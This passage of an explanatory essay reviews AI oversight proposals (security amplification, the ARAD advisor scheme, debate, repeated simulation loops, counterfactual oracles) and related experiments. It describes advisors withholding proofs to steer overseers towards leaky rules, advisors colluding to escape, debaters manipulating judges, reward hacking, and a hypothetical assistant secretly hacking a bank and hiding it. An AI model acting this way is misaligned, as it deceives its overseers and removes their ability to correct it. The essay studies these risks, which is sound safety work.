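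Christiano says that this can't be the right definition and expects a better one. The definition also measures how unusual a query is rather than how harmful it is. A common question might badly upset a particular person and still count as simple, so the plan needs a search as well as a formula.

### Searching the simple queries

Christiano estimates that a person writing a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week will produce roughly 200,000 in a year, and that ten people will produce two million. He guesses that people deliberately looking for corrupting queries would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people writing queries at random. This makes a search equivalent to 100 million random queries quite practical.

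Christiano would be surprised if a search on this scale found anything that corrupted a careful participant. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no corrupting message and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he doesn't know where in between such messages would start to appear. Both numbers are intuitions, and they differ by a factor of 10²².

William Saunders, an alignment researcher who commented on the proposal, worked out how much a person could read at each end of that range.

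| What the person reads | With 10⁸ possible inputs | With 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | about 10 words | about 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The figures for typical English assume that each word adds less than 3 bits of information, because people can guess much of a sentence from the rest of it. If each word added 4 bits, the range would be about 7 to 25 words. Either way, nobody could read a full page of M2's draft, or the long, fact-filled replies that made the AI systems in the persuasion experiments effective.

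Saunders calls this arrangement low-bandwidth oversight. In high-bandwidth oversight, by contrast, a person has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the material as they can. H has worked with high bandwidth throughout the climate project, as have the participants in nearly every experiment on AI advice. Saunders understands Christiano to believe that such a person would probably be corrupted after some number of rounds. He thinks high-bandwidth oversight could still serve as a stopgap, for limited tasks over a limited time.

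A clean search is also evidence only about the people who took part in it as they were at the time. If working with the models for five rounds has changed what H finds convincing, a search that engineers ran before round one may no longer apply to H.

### What someone who reads so little can still do

Splitting a task prevents people from using any skill that works only on a whole problem. Wei Dai suggested translation as an example. A bilingual person can translate a sentence after reading it, but can't break the knowledge they used into small steps. If no copy may read a whole sentence, the translation will get worse. After enough rounds, the group may know no French and only be able to recommend looking in a dictionary.

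Christiano accepts this loss. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He hopes that enough of these overseers, reasoning together, could still work out almost anything, including how to use dictionaries and human translators safely.

As evidence that simple pieces can accomplish a lot, Christiano describes a game in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. One says that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that the edges of the left ear are two lines meeting at 60 degrees, and so on. If they still disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. After playing three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. However, the debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge could see only a pixel. It isn't clear who would play the debaters' part in a group where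 nobody sees much.

Saunders also points out that if there are only 10⁸ things a participant can ever read, engineers could record the participant's response to each one and use the record instead of the participant. At 30 seconds per query, this would take about 400 years of full-time work, which a large company could divide among several hundred people. So anyone who doubts that a huge collection of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it.

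People would have to work out explicitly how to reason in such small steps, and the models would learn those steps instead of learning to reason as people do. This undermines much of the case for imitation, which relied on models acquiring ordinary human judgement and decency without anyone spelling them out.

Persuasion can't change a lookup table's responses, though, which is a great advantage against AI influence. Engineers could record every response before the participants had read any AI output, and the responses would be the same in round fifty. The models could then influence the result only through how the group divides up questions and combines the answers, but the group makes most of its important choices in those two steps.

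### Dai's objection

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai applies the translation example to cooperation. When he tries to be helpful, he forms a picture of the person asking, works out what they probably mean, and looks for an action that suits their request and their values while keeping them in control. Much of this depends on knowledge he can't put into words. Copies that see only fragments would therefore take requests too literally, and might not notice when a sentence has two meanings.

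Engineers must therefore choose between large pieces, which may corrupt the people who read them, and small pieces, which leave out much of what those people know. Dai adds that the group can't avoid this choice by learning the missing skills from people outside the scheme, since it would have to decide how much to show those people, with the same risks.

In Dai's example, he asks an assistant to make some money, and it secretly hacks into his bank, not knowing that this is against his morals. Christiano thought that a competent assistant would probably avoid this, but he classed it as a mistake rather than a failure of corrigibility. He would count it as a failure of corrigibility if the assistant hid the hacking because it knew that Dai would otherwise correct it. Christiano aimed to rule out that kind of disloyalty reliably at the start and let competence grow with amplification. Dai later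 added a note to his post saying that he had used "corrigibility" differently from Christiano.

Christiano's distinction seems right for deciding whether a group is dangerous, since people can correct a loyal assistant that makes mistakes, but it helps less in deciding whom to imitate. If the people in the group are loyal but misread the assignment because each saw only ten words of it, M2 will still learn to misread assignments.

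Saunders defended small pieces by arguing that people could prepare for them. A community of researchers could spend a long time studying ambiguous cases and train participants to handle them, so nobody would have to spot an ambiguity unaided in 15 minutes. Dai replied that participants who follow such training step by step would be "human transistors", carrying out an algorithm that engineers could run on a computer instead.

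Christiano gave two reasons to continue anyway. The algorithm might be hopelessly slow, and amplification could train a fast approximation to it. People can also do more with small inputs than hand-written code can. Dai answered that an algorithm could then replace H from the start. Christiano didn't rule this out. He thought that if amplification works at all, there is about an even chance that it will use an explicit set of reasoning steps that researchers understand, rather than a messier set learned from people. With an explicit set, there would be no human participants for AI outputs to influence.

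Splitting tasks can also introduce errors that no individual makes. In Christiano's example, a group asks "What does the user want?", gets a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question seems harmless, but a copy that looks for the best behavior according to a fixed description has no reason to allow for mistakes in the description, and may treat the user's attempts to correct it as an obstacle. Christiano would have the group ask what it should do given its best guess about the user's values, because a good answer can include checking with the user.

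Every small request needs the same care. A copy that asks for the fastest way to make the user some toast should also ask for the method's pros and cons. Dai and Saunders both misunderstood the example about values when they first read it, though they had studied the proposal more closely than most people. Ordinary participants would presumably need a lot of training to avoid such errors thousands of times a day.

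### Judges who saw one step of an argument

Ought (2020), a research organisation that Saunders had joined, tested whether people can evaluate an argument when each of them sees only one step. The experiment used no machine learning. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and in either case supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined it. Judges who hadn't read the review rated single steps, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

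Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 claims. Judges who saw a claim with no supporting argument did no better than chance. When judges rated the steps of the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. That is encouraging if the main aim is to avoid accepting false claims, but the researchers saw the data before choosing the scoring rule that gave this result. Under a rule that passed a step if about three quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than false, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

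The more successful rule effectively let one very sceptical judge veto a step. Judges tended to believe what they read, and their average rating was usually above 50% even for false claims the experts had invented. Averaging more judges would not remove this shared bias. A veto works better, but it rejected more than half of the true claims.

The mistakes also show what people miss when they read only a fragment. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The characters were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review would know they were adults, but the evidence was scattered through it, and the opposing expert couldn't fit it into a short quotation. In 8 of the 9 cases where the method accepted a false claim,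 judges failed to notice that essential evidence was missing.

Limiting what people read may protect them from a long, hypnotic argument while making it easier for M2 to mislead them through its choice of quotations.

Even these fragments were large by Christiano's standards. A quotation of 200 characters is about 35 words, and a judge might see several of them along with a claim. By Saunders's conversion, that much text allows more than the 10³⁰ possible inputs that Christiano considered unsafe. The judges already lacked context they needed, and low-bandwidth oversight would give them far less.

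Ought expected larger trees of subclaims to help, but couldn't tell from the data whether two levels worked better than one. The experiment tested misleading claims about films rather than messages that turn people against a project. A forum commenter suggested a closer test, in which a malicious expert recommends actions that would give the expert more influence, and people who see only fragments have to notice this. Christiano had earlier tried meta-execution in a programming project, which made him more optimistic, though he reported no measurements. Interest later faded. Another commenter searched the main forum and found one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in three years.

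### Reading the output of a model in training

Christiano first published his account of security amplification in 2016. He later added a note saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own.

The original account also has a limitation that matters more for H, which is that security amplification doesn't directly protect an overseer from the agent they are training. Without distillation after each round, the computation required would grow exponentially, and the overseer can distil safely only if they can understand and judge what the new model is doing. Security amplification therefore relies on sound oversight during training and can't supply it.

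Most of what H reads comes from models the scheme has trained, rather than from strangers' letters. Splitting up the text is meant to remove weaknesses the models inherited from people, but Christiano says it leaves any flaws that training introduced. If an error in distillation makes M2 favour spraying, every copy of M2 that handles a fragment of the letter has the same error.

A strict limit on reading also lets small influences through. M1's suggestion that spraying should get 12% of the budget is one of 101 possible whole percentages, so it carries less than 7 bits of information, while Christiano's safer figure of 10⁸ queries allows about 27 bits. In the experiments on advice, a single number often moved people roughly halfway towards it, and even a one-bit yes or no can sway someone who cannot check it. Meta-execution could hide from a participant what the 12% refers to. The number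 would then not influence that person's view of spraying, but the person also couldn't judge whether 12% was too much.

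## Letting participants use only advice they can check

Cole Wyeth's proposal for taking advice from a slightly smarter machine relies on checking the advice instead of limiting how much H reads. Wyeth developed it with Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. They call it Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation, or ARAD, and it has four steps:

1. The scheme starts with a "principal", a person whose values seem worth preserving.
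2. Engineers build an "advisor" that is slightly smarter than the principal.
3. The principal consults the advisor under fixed rules, which determine what advice the principal may ask for and use.
4. Engineers train a model to imitate the pair. This model becomes the next principal and gets a smarter advisor.

Wyeth hopes for a mathematical proof that, under the right rules, advice never leaves the principal worse off on average. He acknowledges that most of the mathematics remains to be done, including designing the rules.

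In iterated amplification, Christiano would extend H's abilities with copies of a model that imitates H. Wyeth would instead give H a separate advisor, which engineers may train by any method that makes it smart enough. Nothing in that training ties the advisor to H's values, so the rules have to work even if it is trying to mislead H.

Wyeth thinks he could safely take advice from someone who was as clever as him but thought one and a half times as fast. Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, and he could ignore anything he couldn't check. He doesn't claim this would work with an advisor far smarter than the person it advises.

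### Two gambles

Wyeth and Demski explain the idea with a game. A player can take a sure $6 or accept a gamble, in which one of ten numbers is drawn at random and the player gets $10 if that number pays. To find out whether a number pays, the player would have to reverse a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to run forwards but very hard to run backwards. The player can't do this, so each number seems to have an even chance of paying. The gamble is therefore worth $5 on average, so the player should take the $6.

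Now suppose an advisor can reverse the function. The advisor can't lie about a number, because the player can check its answer by running the function forwards. If the advisor shows that seven of the numbers pay, the gamble is worth at least $7 and the player should accept.

If the advisor shows only five numbers that pay, the player has to ask why it stopped there. It may have worked out all ten and left out five that fail, in which case the gamble is worth $5. The gamble can be the worse choice even if the advisor isn't hostile. If the advisor points out five paying numbers whenever it can find five, the gamble is worth about $5.99 on average when it does so, slightly less than the sure $6.

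In the second gamble, five of the numbers use a different function, which is too hard for even the advisor to reverse. The advisor shows that the other five all pay. It can't have hidden bad news about numbers it couldn't work out, so each of those still has an even chance of paying. The gamble is worth 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $10 = $7.50, and the player should accept.

| What the advisor shows | What the player assumes about the rest | Value of the gamble |
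|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Even chance for all ten | $5 |
| Seven numbers that pay | The other three fail | $7 |
| Five that pay, and it could have worked out all ten | The other five fail | $5 |
| Five that pay, and the rest are too hard for it | Even chance for the other five | $7.50 |

Wyeth and Demski call this attitude cryptographic pessimism. The player assumes the worst about anything the advisor could have worked out and withheld, and treats everything else as ordinary chance. If H took this attitude to M1's true figure about food waste, H would have to assume that every figure M1 left out supported the opposite conclusion. That would protect H from a biased selection of figures, but H could rarely act on the figures M1 gave.

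### An advisor that can only answer or stay silent

By default, Wyeth would let the advisor prove or disprove only statements that the principal chooses. A program checks each proof, so the principal never has to read it. The advisor can't prove anything false, so its only choice is whether to answer, which gives it one bit of influence per question. Wyeth pictures advisors locked in a small dark room, receiving theorems on slips of paper and passing back proofs.

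A commenter tested the idea by reversing the roles. Suppose people wanted to bring down a hostile alien civilisation that ignored every message except valid mathematical proofs, and human mathematics was a thousand years ahead. The people might well find a proof that did some damage. Another commenter answered that the senders here choose the theorem, which gives them far more freedom. Under Wyeth's rule, the aliens would choose the theorem and throw the proof away unread.

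An advisor can still influence the principal, H, by withholding advice. Suppose H has to choose between two sets of rules for dealing with the next advisor and asks for a proof that each is secure. The current advisor could prove both secure, but it has noticed that the second set leaks information through the timing of replies, which the proof doesn't cover. It proves only the second set secure, so H picks that one.

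If H asks a hundred questions and the advisor can answer or stay silent on each, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible patterns of response. Christiano considered that many possible inputs fairly unsafe, but these are less dangerous than the number suggests, because H learns only which questions were answered and reads nothing the advisor wrote. Wyeth thinks an advisor would have to be far smarter than people to use a hundred such bits against them, if it could at all.

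He suggests choosing the sequence of questions carefully, so that the advisor has fewer chances to withhold proofs strategically. He would also train the advisor to produce as many proofs as possible that the principal can safely use, so that withholding one lowers its score. This should discourage the advisor from withholding proofs routinely, but withholding three crucial proofs out of ten thousand would barely lower its score.

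Proofs suit some of the work in such a scheme. An early advisor could look for security holes in the software that will connect H to a later advisor, or prove that a faster proof checker is as reliable as the one H already trusts. Proofs are of little use for the climate report, since no theorem can establish how much food people waste or how spraying would affect the monsoon. Wyeth wants to extend the method to less rigorous arguments with statistical guarantees, but nobody has worked out how.

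Until someone does, H could accept only claims from M1 that cite a source H can look up. Raters in the Google DeepMind experiment did something similar when they saw quoted evidence without a verdict. M1 could still mislead H through its choice of sources.

### Objections to the plan

In the gambles, harm means ending up with less money. One commenter objected that proving a piece of real advice harmless would require a perfect mathematical model of the world in which H will act on it. Wyeth replied that he wants only a model of which types of advice reliably help people pursue their goals. The gambles show that such a model is possible in a very small world, but not that anyone could build one for a climate budget.

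The researcher Steven Byrnes doubted the imitation step. He thought imitation could capture what a person knows at one moment, but not how someone who works on a hard problem for months comes to understand things that nobody understood before. He proposed a test with AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Engineers would stop its training at grandmaster level, give another model the full record of its progress, and ask that model to continue improving to a far superhuman level without practice games or further training.

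Byrnes was sure this would fail. Wyeth agreed at first, then said a future imitator could succeed if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero needs.

Engineers could instead add a separate method that lets the imitator keep learning on the job. Byrnes pointed out that the safety argument for imitation would then no longer apply. For example, if a Pac-Man program learned by copying people who were nice to the ghosts, and engineers then trained it to raise its score, it would soon stop treating them nicely.

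Wyeth would rely on imitation alone, using better algorithms that also copy how people learn. If that worked, it would create a new problem for iterated training. M2 would learn how H changes over months of working with an advisor, and would presumably keep changing in the same way, for better or worse.

Advisors might also work together. An early one could push H towards insecure rules for a later one in exchange for help escaping. Byrnes added that they wouldn't need to bargain if they shared an unwanted goal. Wyeth thought this very unlikely because each advisor comes from a separate training run, and he would never let an advisor design the next set of rules on its own. Separate runs may not give much protection, though, if the same company trains every advisor with similar data and methods.

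Wyeth himself estimated a 25% chance of catastrophic failure even if everyone did everything right. The imitated principal might go insane because the copy was poor, ran in isolation under unnatural conditions, or read the wrong advice. He thought this would probably happen near human level, where people might still recover from it.

He later added a note saying he doubts the plan is workable, for reasons related to his essay *paradigms for computation*. One problem is that engineers can't easily limit what a language-model advisor can compute. They can limit its time on each question, but it may have done a huge amount of calculation during training and stored the results.

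The second gamble was worth $7.50 only because the advisor couldn't reverse the harder function. If the advisor might have done that work in advance, the player has to assume the worst about the unseen numbers again, and the value falls back to $5. Wyeth still thinks the plan is useful as a simplified problem for theorists.

### Adding an advisor who disagrees

The player could avoid this problem by consulting a second, equally able advisor whose goal is for the first to lose. If the first shows five numbers that pay and the second shows five that fail, the player knows the gamble is worth $5, however much either advisor computed beforehand.

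This is the appeal of debate between equally capable models, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. The proposal depends on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. The second advisor's evidence about the gamble is conclusive, but in most debates the judge has to weigh arguments and can't simply check them. Wyeth calls it insane to let a person read a debate between superintelligent systems.

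With current models, debate seems to help people more than a single advisor. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after a three-round exchange with GPT-4o. In 448 sessions, two copies of the model argued opposite sides. In another 448, a single copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time. Participants could ask questions in both arrangements.

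Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single advisor barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The single-advisor average combines two large, opposite effects, which appear when the sessions are grouped by whether the advisor was right.

| Who advised the judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One advisor, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One advisor, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
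| Two advisors, arguing for opposite answers | 63% | 70% |

A judge with a truthful advisor therefore did better without the debate. On these figures, judges would do better with a single advisor than with debate if the advisor were right more than about 70% of the time, and M2 might well be right that often. But H is in the scheme partly to catch M2's mistakes, and debate makes by far the biggest difference when the advisor is wrong.

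Judges with mainstream views gained most. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one advisor. Sceptical judges also finished with higher accuracy after debate (69.0% compared with 64.3%), but this difference could be due to chance.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate. Their Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after a single advisor. Always claiming 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debate and did worse after a single advisor.

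### Judges who start with the wrong belief

An H who has absorbed M1's bias over several rounds would enter a debate with a mistaken belief. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had 507 people each judge one question about little-known scientific or technological developments, using debates written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. About half of them held a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

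Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single advisor fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may have come from people who first guessed wrong and then guessed again. Two other groups read debates before a discussion, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 percentage points, but neither increase was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

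Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. Their accuracy was 58.4%, not reliably better than chance, so it's unclear whether debate corrects the underlying belief or only the answer being debated.

Pooling several judges' verdicts helped more than having the judges talk. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts, weighted by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Discussion among people who had read the same debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

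Judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, as it was for about a quarter of verdicts. Engineers could train M3 only on these high-confidence verdicts, though the dataset would probably lean towards easy questions.

Engineers could avoid lasting influence on H by having a fixed AI model judge the debates, since reading them wouldn't change the model. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time. In tests by Carro and colleagues, however, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but gave most other AI judges no clear benefit, and some weak ones did worse.

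How much debate helps also depends on what the debaters know. Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments in which debate beat a single advisor when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When everyone had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that researchers have often studied judges who lack decisive evidence. H lacks such evidence about rice farming, and two copies of M2 debating the question could cite studies H has never seen.

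### Tactics that work for either side

Whether truth has the advantage in a debate depends on what sways the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI models write 68 debates about detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side tried to manipulate the judge by anchoring them on early information, slipping in fallacies, using needless jargon, or padding the argument. The truthful side did this in half of those debates.

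Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. The experiment was too small to confirm the effect of any single tactic. Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a tactic. Of those, 48% picked that side, compared with 63% of everyone else.

Two features of the design probably made the tactics look stronger than they would be in a live debate. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also reused the opponent's speeches from the version without the tactic, so the opponent could not warn the judge about it, as a live opponent might have done and is largely there to do.

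Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order may explain this difference, but so may the stories, because the truthful side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. The two rates average 52%, so telling the truth helped a debater less than using a tactic did. The researchers had made the task hard, because the rival suspect they chose for each story was the innocent one whom readers most often blamed.

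Among the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the others 46%. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that H should look for the parts of a debate that H can check and give less weight to the rest.

If engineers also train each new version of the debaters on the speeches that win H's verdict, an 8.6-point advantage can build up, as it did for slick replies under approval training. Tactics that beat plain speeches 58.6% of the time would spread from 10% of speeches to about 36% over ten updates.

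*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate in real training, using an AI judge weaker than the models being trained. Debate reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. But the researchers expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless engineers add measures to restrict them. They also warn that their judge and debaters were similar models, so a human judge might fail in different ways.

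### Overseeing a much stronger system

None of these experiments shows what happens as the debaters pull ahead of the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this with Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert a gap in skill into a chance of winning:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues used models' Chatbot Arena ratings to measure their general ability. They also gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in each of four games. The games were debate, Mafia (in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer), a contest to hide and find malicious code, and a role-played escape from an AI company.

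In the researchers' main test of debate, better models were better judges, but better debaters weren't harder to judge. This is encouraging, although they expected the second result because each debater faces an opponent.

They next calculated how likely a chain of overseers would be to succeed. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next, much as M2 might help to judge M3. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and five steps that each succeed 90% of the time leave a 59% chance of overall success. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer, and with the number of steps chosen to maximize the chance of success, the estimated chance was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for the escape.

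Debate leads the other games mostly because guessing succeeds more often in it. A judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. Debate's success rate of 51.7% at that gap is therefore barely better than guessing.

The estimate assumes that the measured trends continue in a straight line, and that debaters oppose each other rather than cooperate to fool the judge. It comes from experiments in which the researchers told the models to deceive instead of training them to, and all the judges were AI models. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly measure how much users like a model's replies, not just its ability.

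The calculation's least realistic assumption for an iterated scheme is that each link succeeds or fails independently. If M2 has an undetected bias and helps H judge M3, it may fail to flag the same bias in M3, and the later links would then be weaker than calculated.

### Protection or a second persuader

A second advisor protects H when it has a reason to reveal what the first one hid. Two copies of M2 may not have that reason, because they share M2's blind spots. Suppose one argues for giving spraying 12% of the climate budget and the other argues for 8%. Even if they expose each other's errors thoroughly and H weighs their arguments carefully, H may settle on 9%. Without their advice, H would have chosen 4%, which neither debater had a reason to mention. Engineers could assign one copy to argue for 4%, but only if they already knew that M2 leaned towards spraying.

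An opponent also can't help much against a corrupting message, because a reply works only if H is still judging soundly when it arrives. A debate gives H two sources of corrupting messages instead of one, and if engineers reward the debaters for winning, each has an incentive to find such a message. Wyeth's objection is strongest here, though nothing in the experiments suggests that current debaters have found a corrupting message.

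Engineers could combine the two approaches by letting the debaters submit only things that H or a program can check, such as a proof, a calculation or a quotation with its source. Neither debater could then win with padding or jargon, and each could supply what the other left out, as the second advisor did in the gamble. This might work well for questions about the monsoon or the cost of food waste, but nothing the debaters could submit would settle a value judgement.

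## Restarting participants and keeping some of them unexposed

To learn that H would have given spraying 4% of the budget without M2's advice, engineers need an answer from someone M2 hasn't influenced. They can't return the real H to H's state before round one, but they can restart an imitation of H as often as they like. They can also keep some real people away from the models altogether.

### Waking up on the same morning

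In Vanessa Kosoy's repeated loops, a model simulates a researcher who works for a short time and leaves notes. The simulation then restarts at nearly the same date, and the researcher wakes up with the notes from every earlier loop but doesn't remember writing them.

Kosoy proposes this design mainly to avoid predicting a future in which a hostile AI may have taken over, rather than to prevent persuasion. Suppose engineers want twenty years of H's thinking, so they ask a model to predict the report H will write in 2046. An accurate prediction has to account for the chance that a hostile AI will have taken over by then and will be writing under H's name, so the predicted report could be an attempt to manipulate its readers. Simulating a thousand weeks, all set in the present, provides nearly as much work without a prediction about 2046.

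The loops help more because of when they take place than because they are short. If the predictor assigns a 1% annual chance to a takeover, including this year, and simulates each week independently, about 18% of thousand-week chains would contain a week in which a hostile AI writes the notes, and participants in every later loop would read them. The chance would be the same for one unbroken stretch of that length. If the chance of a takeover in the present week is only one in a million, the figure drops to 0.1%. Kosoy accepts that some risk remains, but adds that it shrinks further if the model has enough information about the world to rule out a current takeover with confidence.

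Restarting also removes lasting changes in the person. A simulated H could learn the assistant's bias, as Glickman and Sharot's participants learned the network's, but would lose it at the end of each loop, along with any built-up trust in the assistant. The toy recursion assumes that H starts every round from a sound position, so this assumption holds for a restarted H if H was sound on the original morning.

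The notes from earlier loops remain after a restart. In loop 40, H reads "spraying: 12%, checked" in recognisably H's own style, but has no memory of how careful the check was. H may well trust this more than the same figure from M1, though nobody seems to have measured that. Any error in the figure then passes from loop to loop through the notes, at whatever uptake weight H gives them.

H also can't read everything. If each week leaves one page of 400 words, a thousand weeks leave 400,000 words, which would take about 27 hours of H's 40-hour week to read. H would have to rely on summaries from earlier loops, and a summary can easily include a conclusion but omit the doubts about it. In a relay experiment, people took over one another's unfinished problems under time pressure. One participant compared this to coming back to one's own work after a break. Without the right notes, it took time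 and effort to work out what had already happened. H would be under the same pressure to accept a note and get on with the job.

Engineers could run two chains from the same morning without sharing notes between them. If one chain ends at 12% for spraying and the other at 3%, the difference came from the notes or from chance, since H was the same in both. Engineers can conclude less if the chains agree, because H may make the same mistake every time.

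### Checking against the real researcher

Kosoy suggests that the model occasionally query the real researcher, H, to check that its predictions are still accurate. To check loop 500, engineers would give the real H the notes from the first 499 loops and ask what H would do next. This tests whether the model imitates H accurately, but not whether the notes have misled H, because the real H would be reading the same notes. To test that, engineers would have to give someone the original question without the notes.

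Each check also exposes the person who does it. After reading 499 loops of notes about spraying, the real H can't forget them before the next check. Engineers could query each researcher in a pool only once, but then a hundred checks would take a hundred people, and the model would have to imitate the pool instead of one person.

Kosoy expects that in practice the restart date would move forward with the real one. The simulated H would then start each loop as the real H is now, including whatever H has picked up from AI text. Engineers could instead fix the date at a morning before round one, but the real H would keep changing and become a steadily worse check on the simulation.

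### Scoring a model only when nobody reads its answer

A different approach leaves people as they are and changes which of their answers count. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. It can still influence the world through its answers, so they reward it only when nobody reads them:

1. People ask the oracle to predict some quantity F, such as a company's profit, and it gives an answer, o.
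2. With a small probability, a random draw triggers an "erasure", and nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the prediction.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest estimate gets the best expected score. One example is −(F − o)². The oracle does best by giving the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the prediction, so it gains nothing by choosing an answer for its effect on readers.

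Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. When the public reads a prediction, a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if the public reads a prediction of 6. The network learned only from unread predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published predictions stayed wrong because publishing them changed the profits.

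If engineers had instead retrained the network on the profits that followed publication, then by the same formula it would next have predicted 7.8 for that company, and the company would have made 8.9. Both figures would then climb to 10.5 and stay there. This is the toy recursion with w = 0.6 and e = 1.8. At 10.5 the prediction would match the company's profit every time, so an engineer who looked only at the error would think the network was perfect.

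Christiano proposed something similar for human oversight. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, a system flips a biased coin whenever it needs a person's judgement. It consults the person only if the coin lands heads, which might happen 0.001% of the time, and otherwise follows the judgement it predicts the person would have given. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds that engineers should wait until the model has acted before choosing which tasks a person labels. If the model can't predict the choice, the tasks it learns from can't differ noticeably from the tasks people use it for.

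Wei Dai connected the two ideas in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In a related exchange, another commenter thought the oracle could only answer questions whose answers a machine can check, because the oracle could manipulate any person who scored them. Dai replied that people can supply the right answer as long as they see only the question, and a program can then measure how close the oracle's answer is to theirs.

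### What unaided training data would cost

The climate project could adopt this method. M2 would write a report for every assignment, and engineers would seal it. They would then pick 5% of the assignments at random, have a person write each of those reports unaided, and train the next model on the results. For the other 95%, people would read and use M2's report, and no training would follow, so nobody's reaction to M2's text would enter the data. Keeping the reports from round one would also give engineers some clean data, but this method produces new human answers to whatever assignments arrive in round five.

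But H can't write the unaided reports if H spends nineteen days out of twenty reading M2's output. The sealed report wouldn't influence H, but what H read on the other nineteen days would. Engineers have to keep particular people unexposed as well as particular tasks.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of a similar leak. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle will predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. A comment under Dai's post extends the problem to separate groups that each run their own oracle, since each oracle then learns from events that the others' published answers have influenced. Similarly, an unaided participant who asks another company's chatbot about rice farming has been exposed to AI output.

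*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only inside the oracle's planning model, so nobody has to withhold real answers. This would save the climate project the expense of unaided work. But the system would already need information about how people write reports without help, which it was supposed to get from the unaided reports.

The greater difficulty is that if M3 and every later model are trained only on unaided reports, they all imitate one person working alone, as M1 did. By the forum commenter's count, the group behind the tenth model would have one member instead of 1,023. Reading the model's answers both influences H and gives H the benefit of amplification, so a rule that blocks all such reading removes both.

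Engineers could recover some of the benefit by giving unaided people more time. Christiano points out that a person in the counterfactual loop can take hours over a decision that the machine made in seconds, and that any group could fill the role, even a democracy. If engineers select only 0.001% of assignments, they can spend 2,000 hours of human work on each selected one and still average only 72 seconds per assignment overall. But if a model needs a thousand such reports to learn from, producing them would take two million hours, or about a year's work for a thousand people, and iterated amplification was supposed to avoid the need for that much human work.

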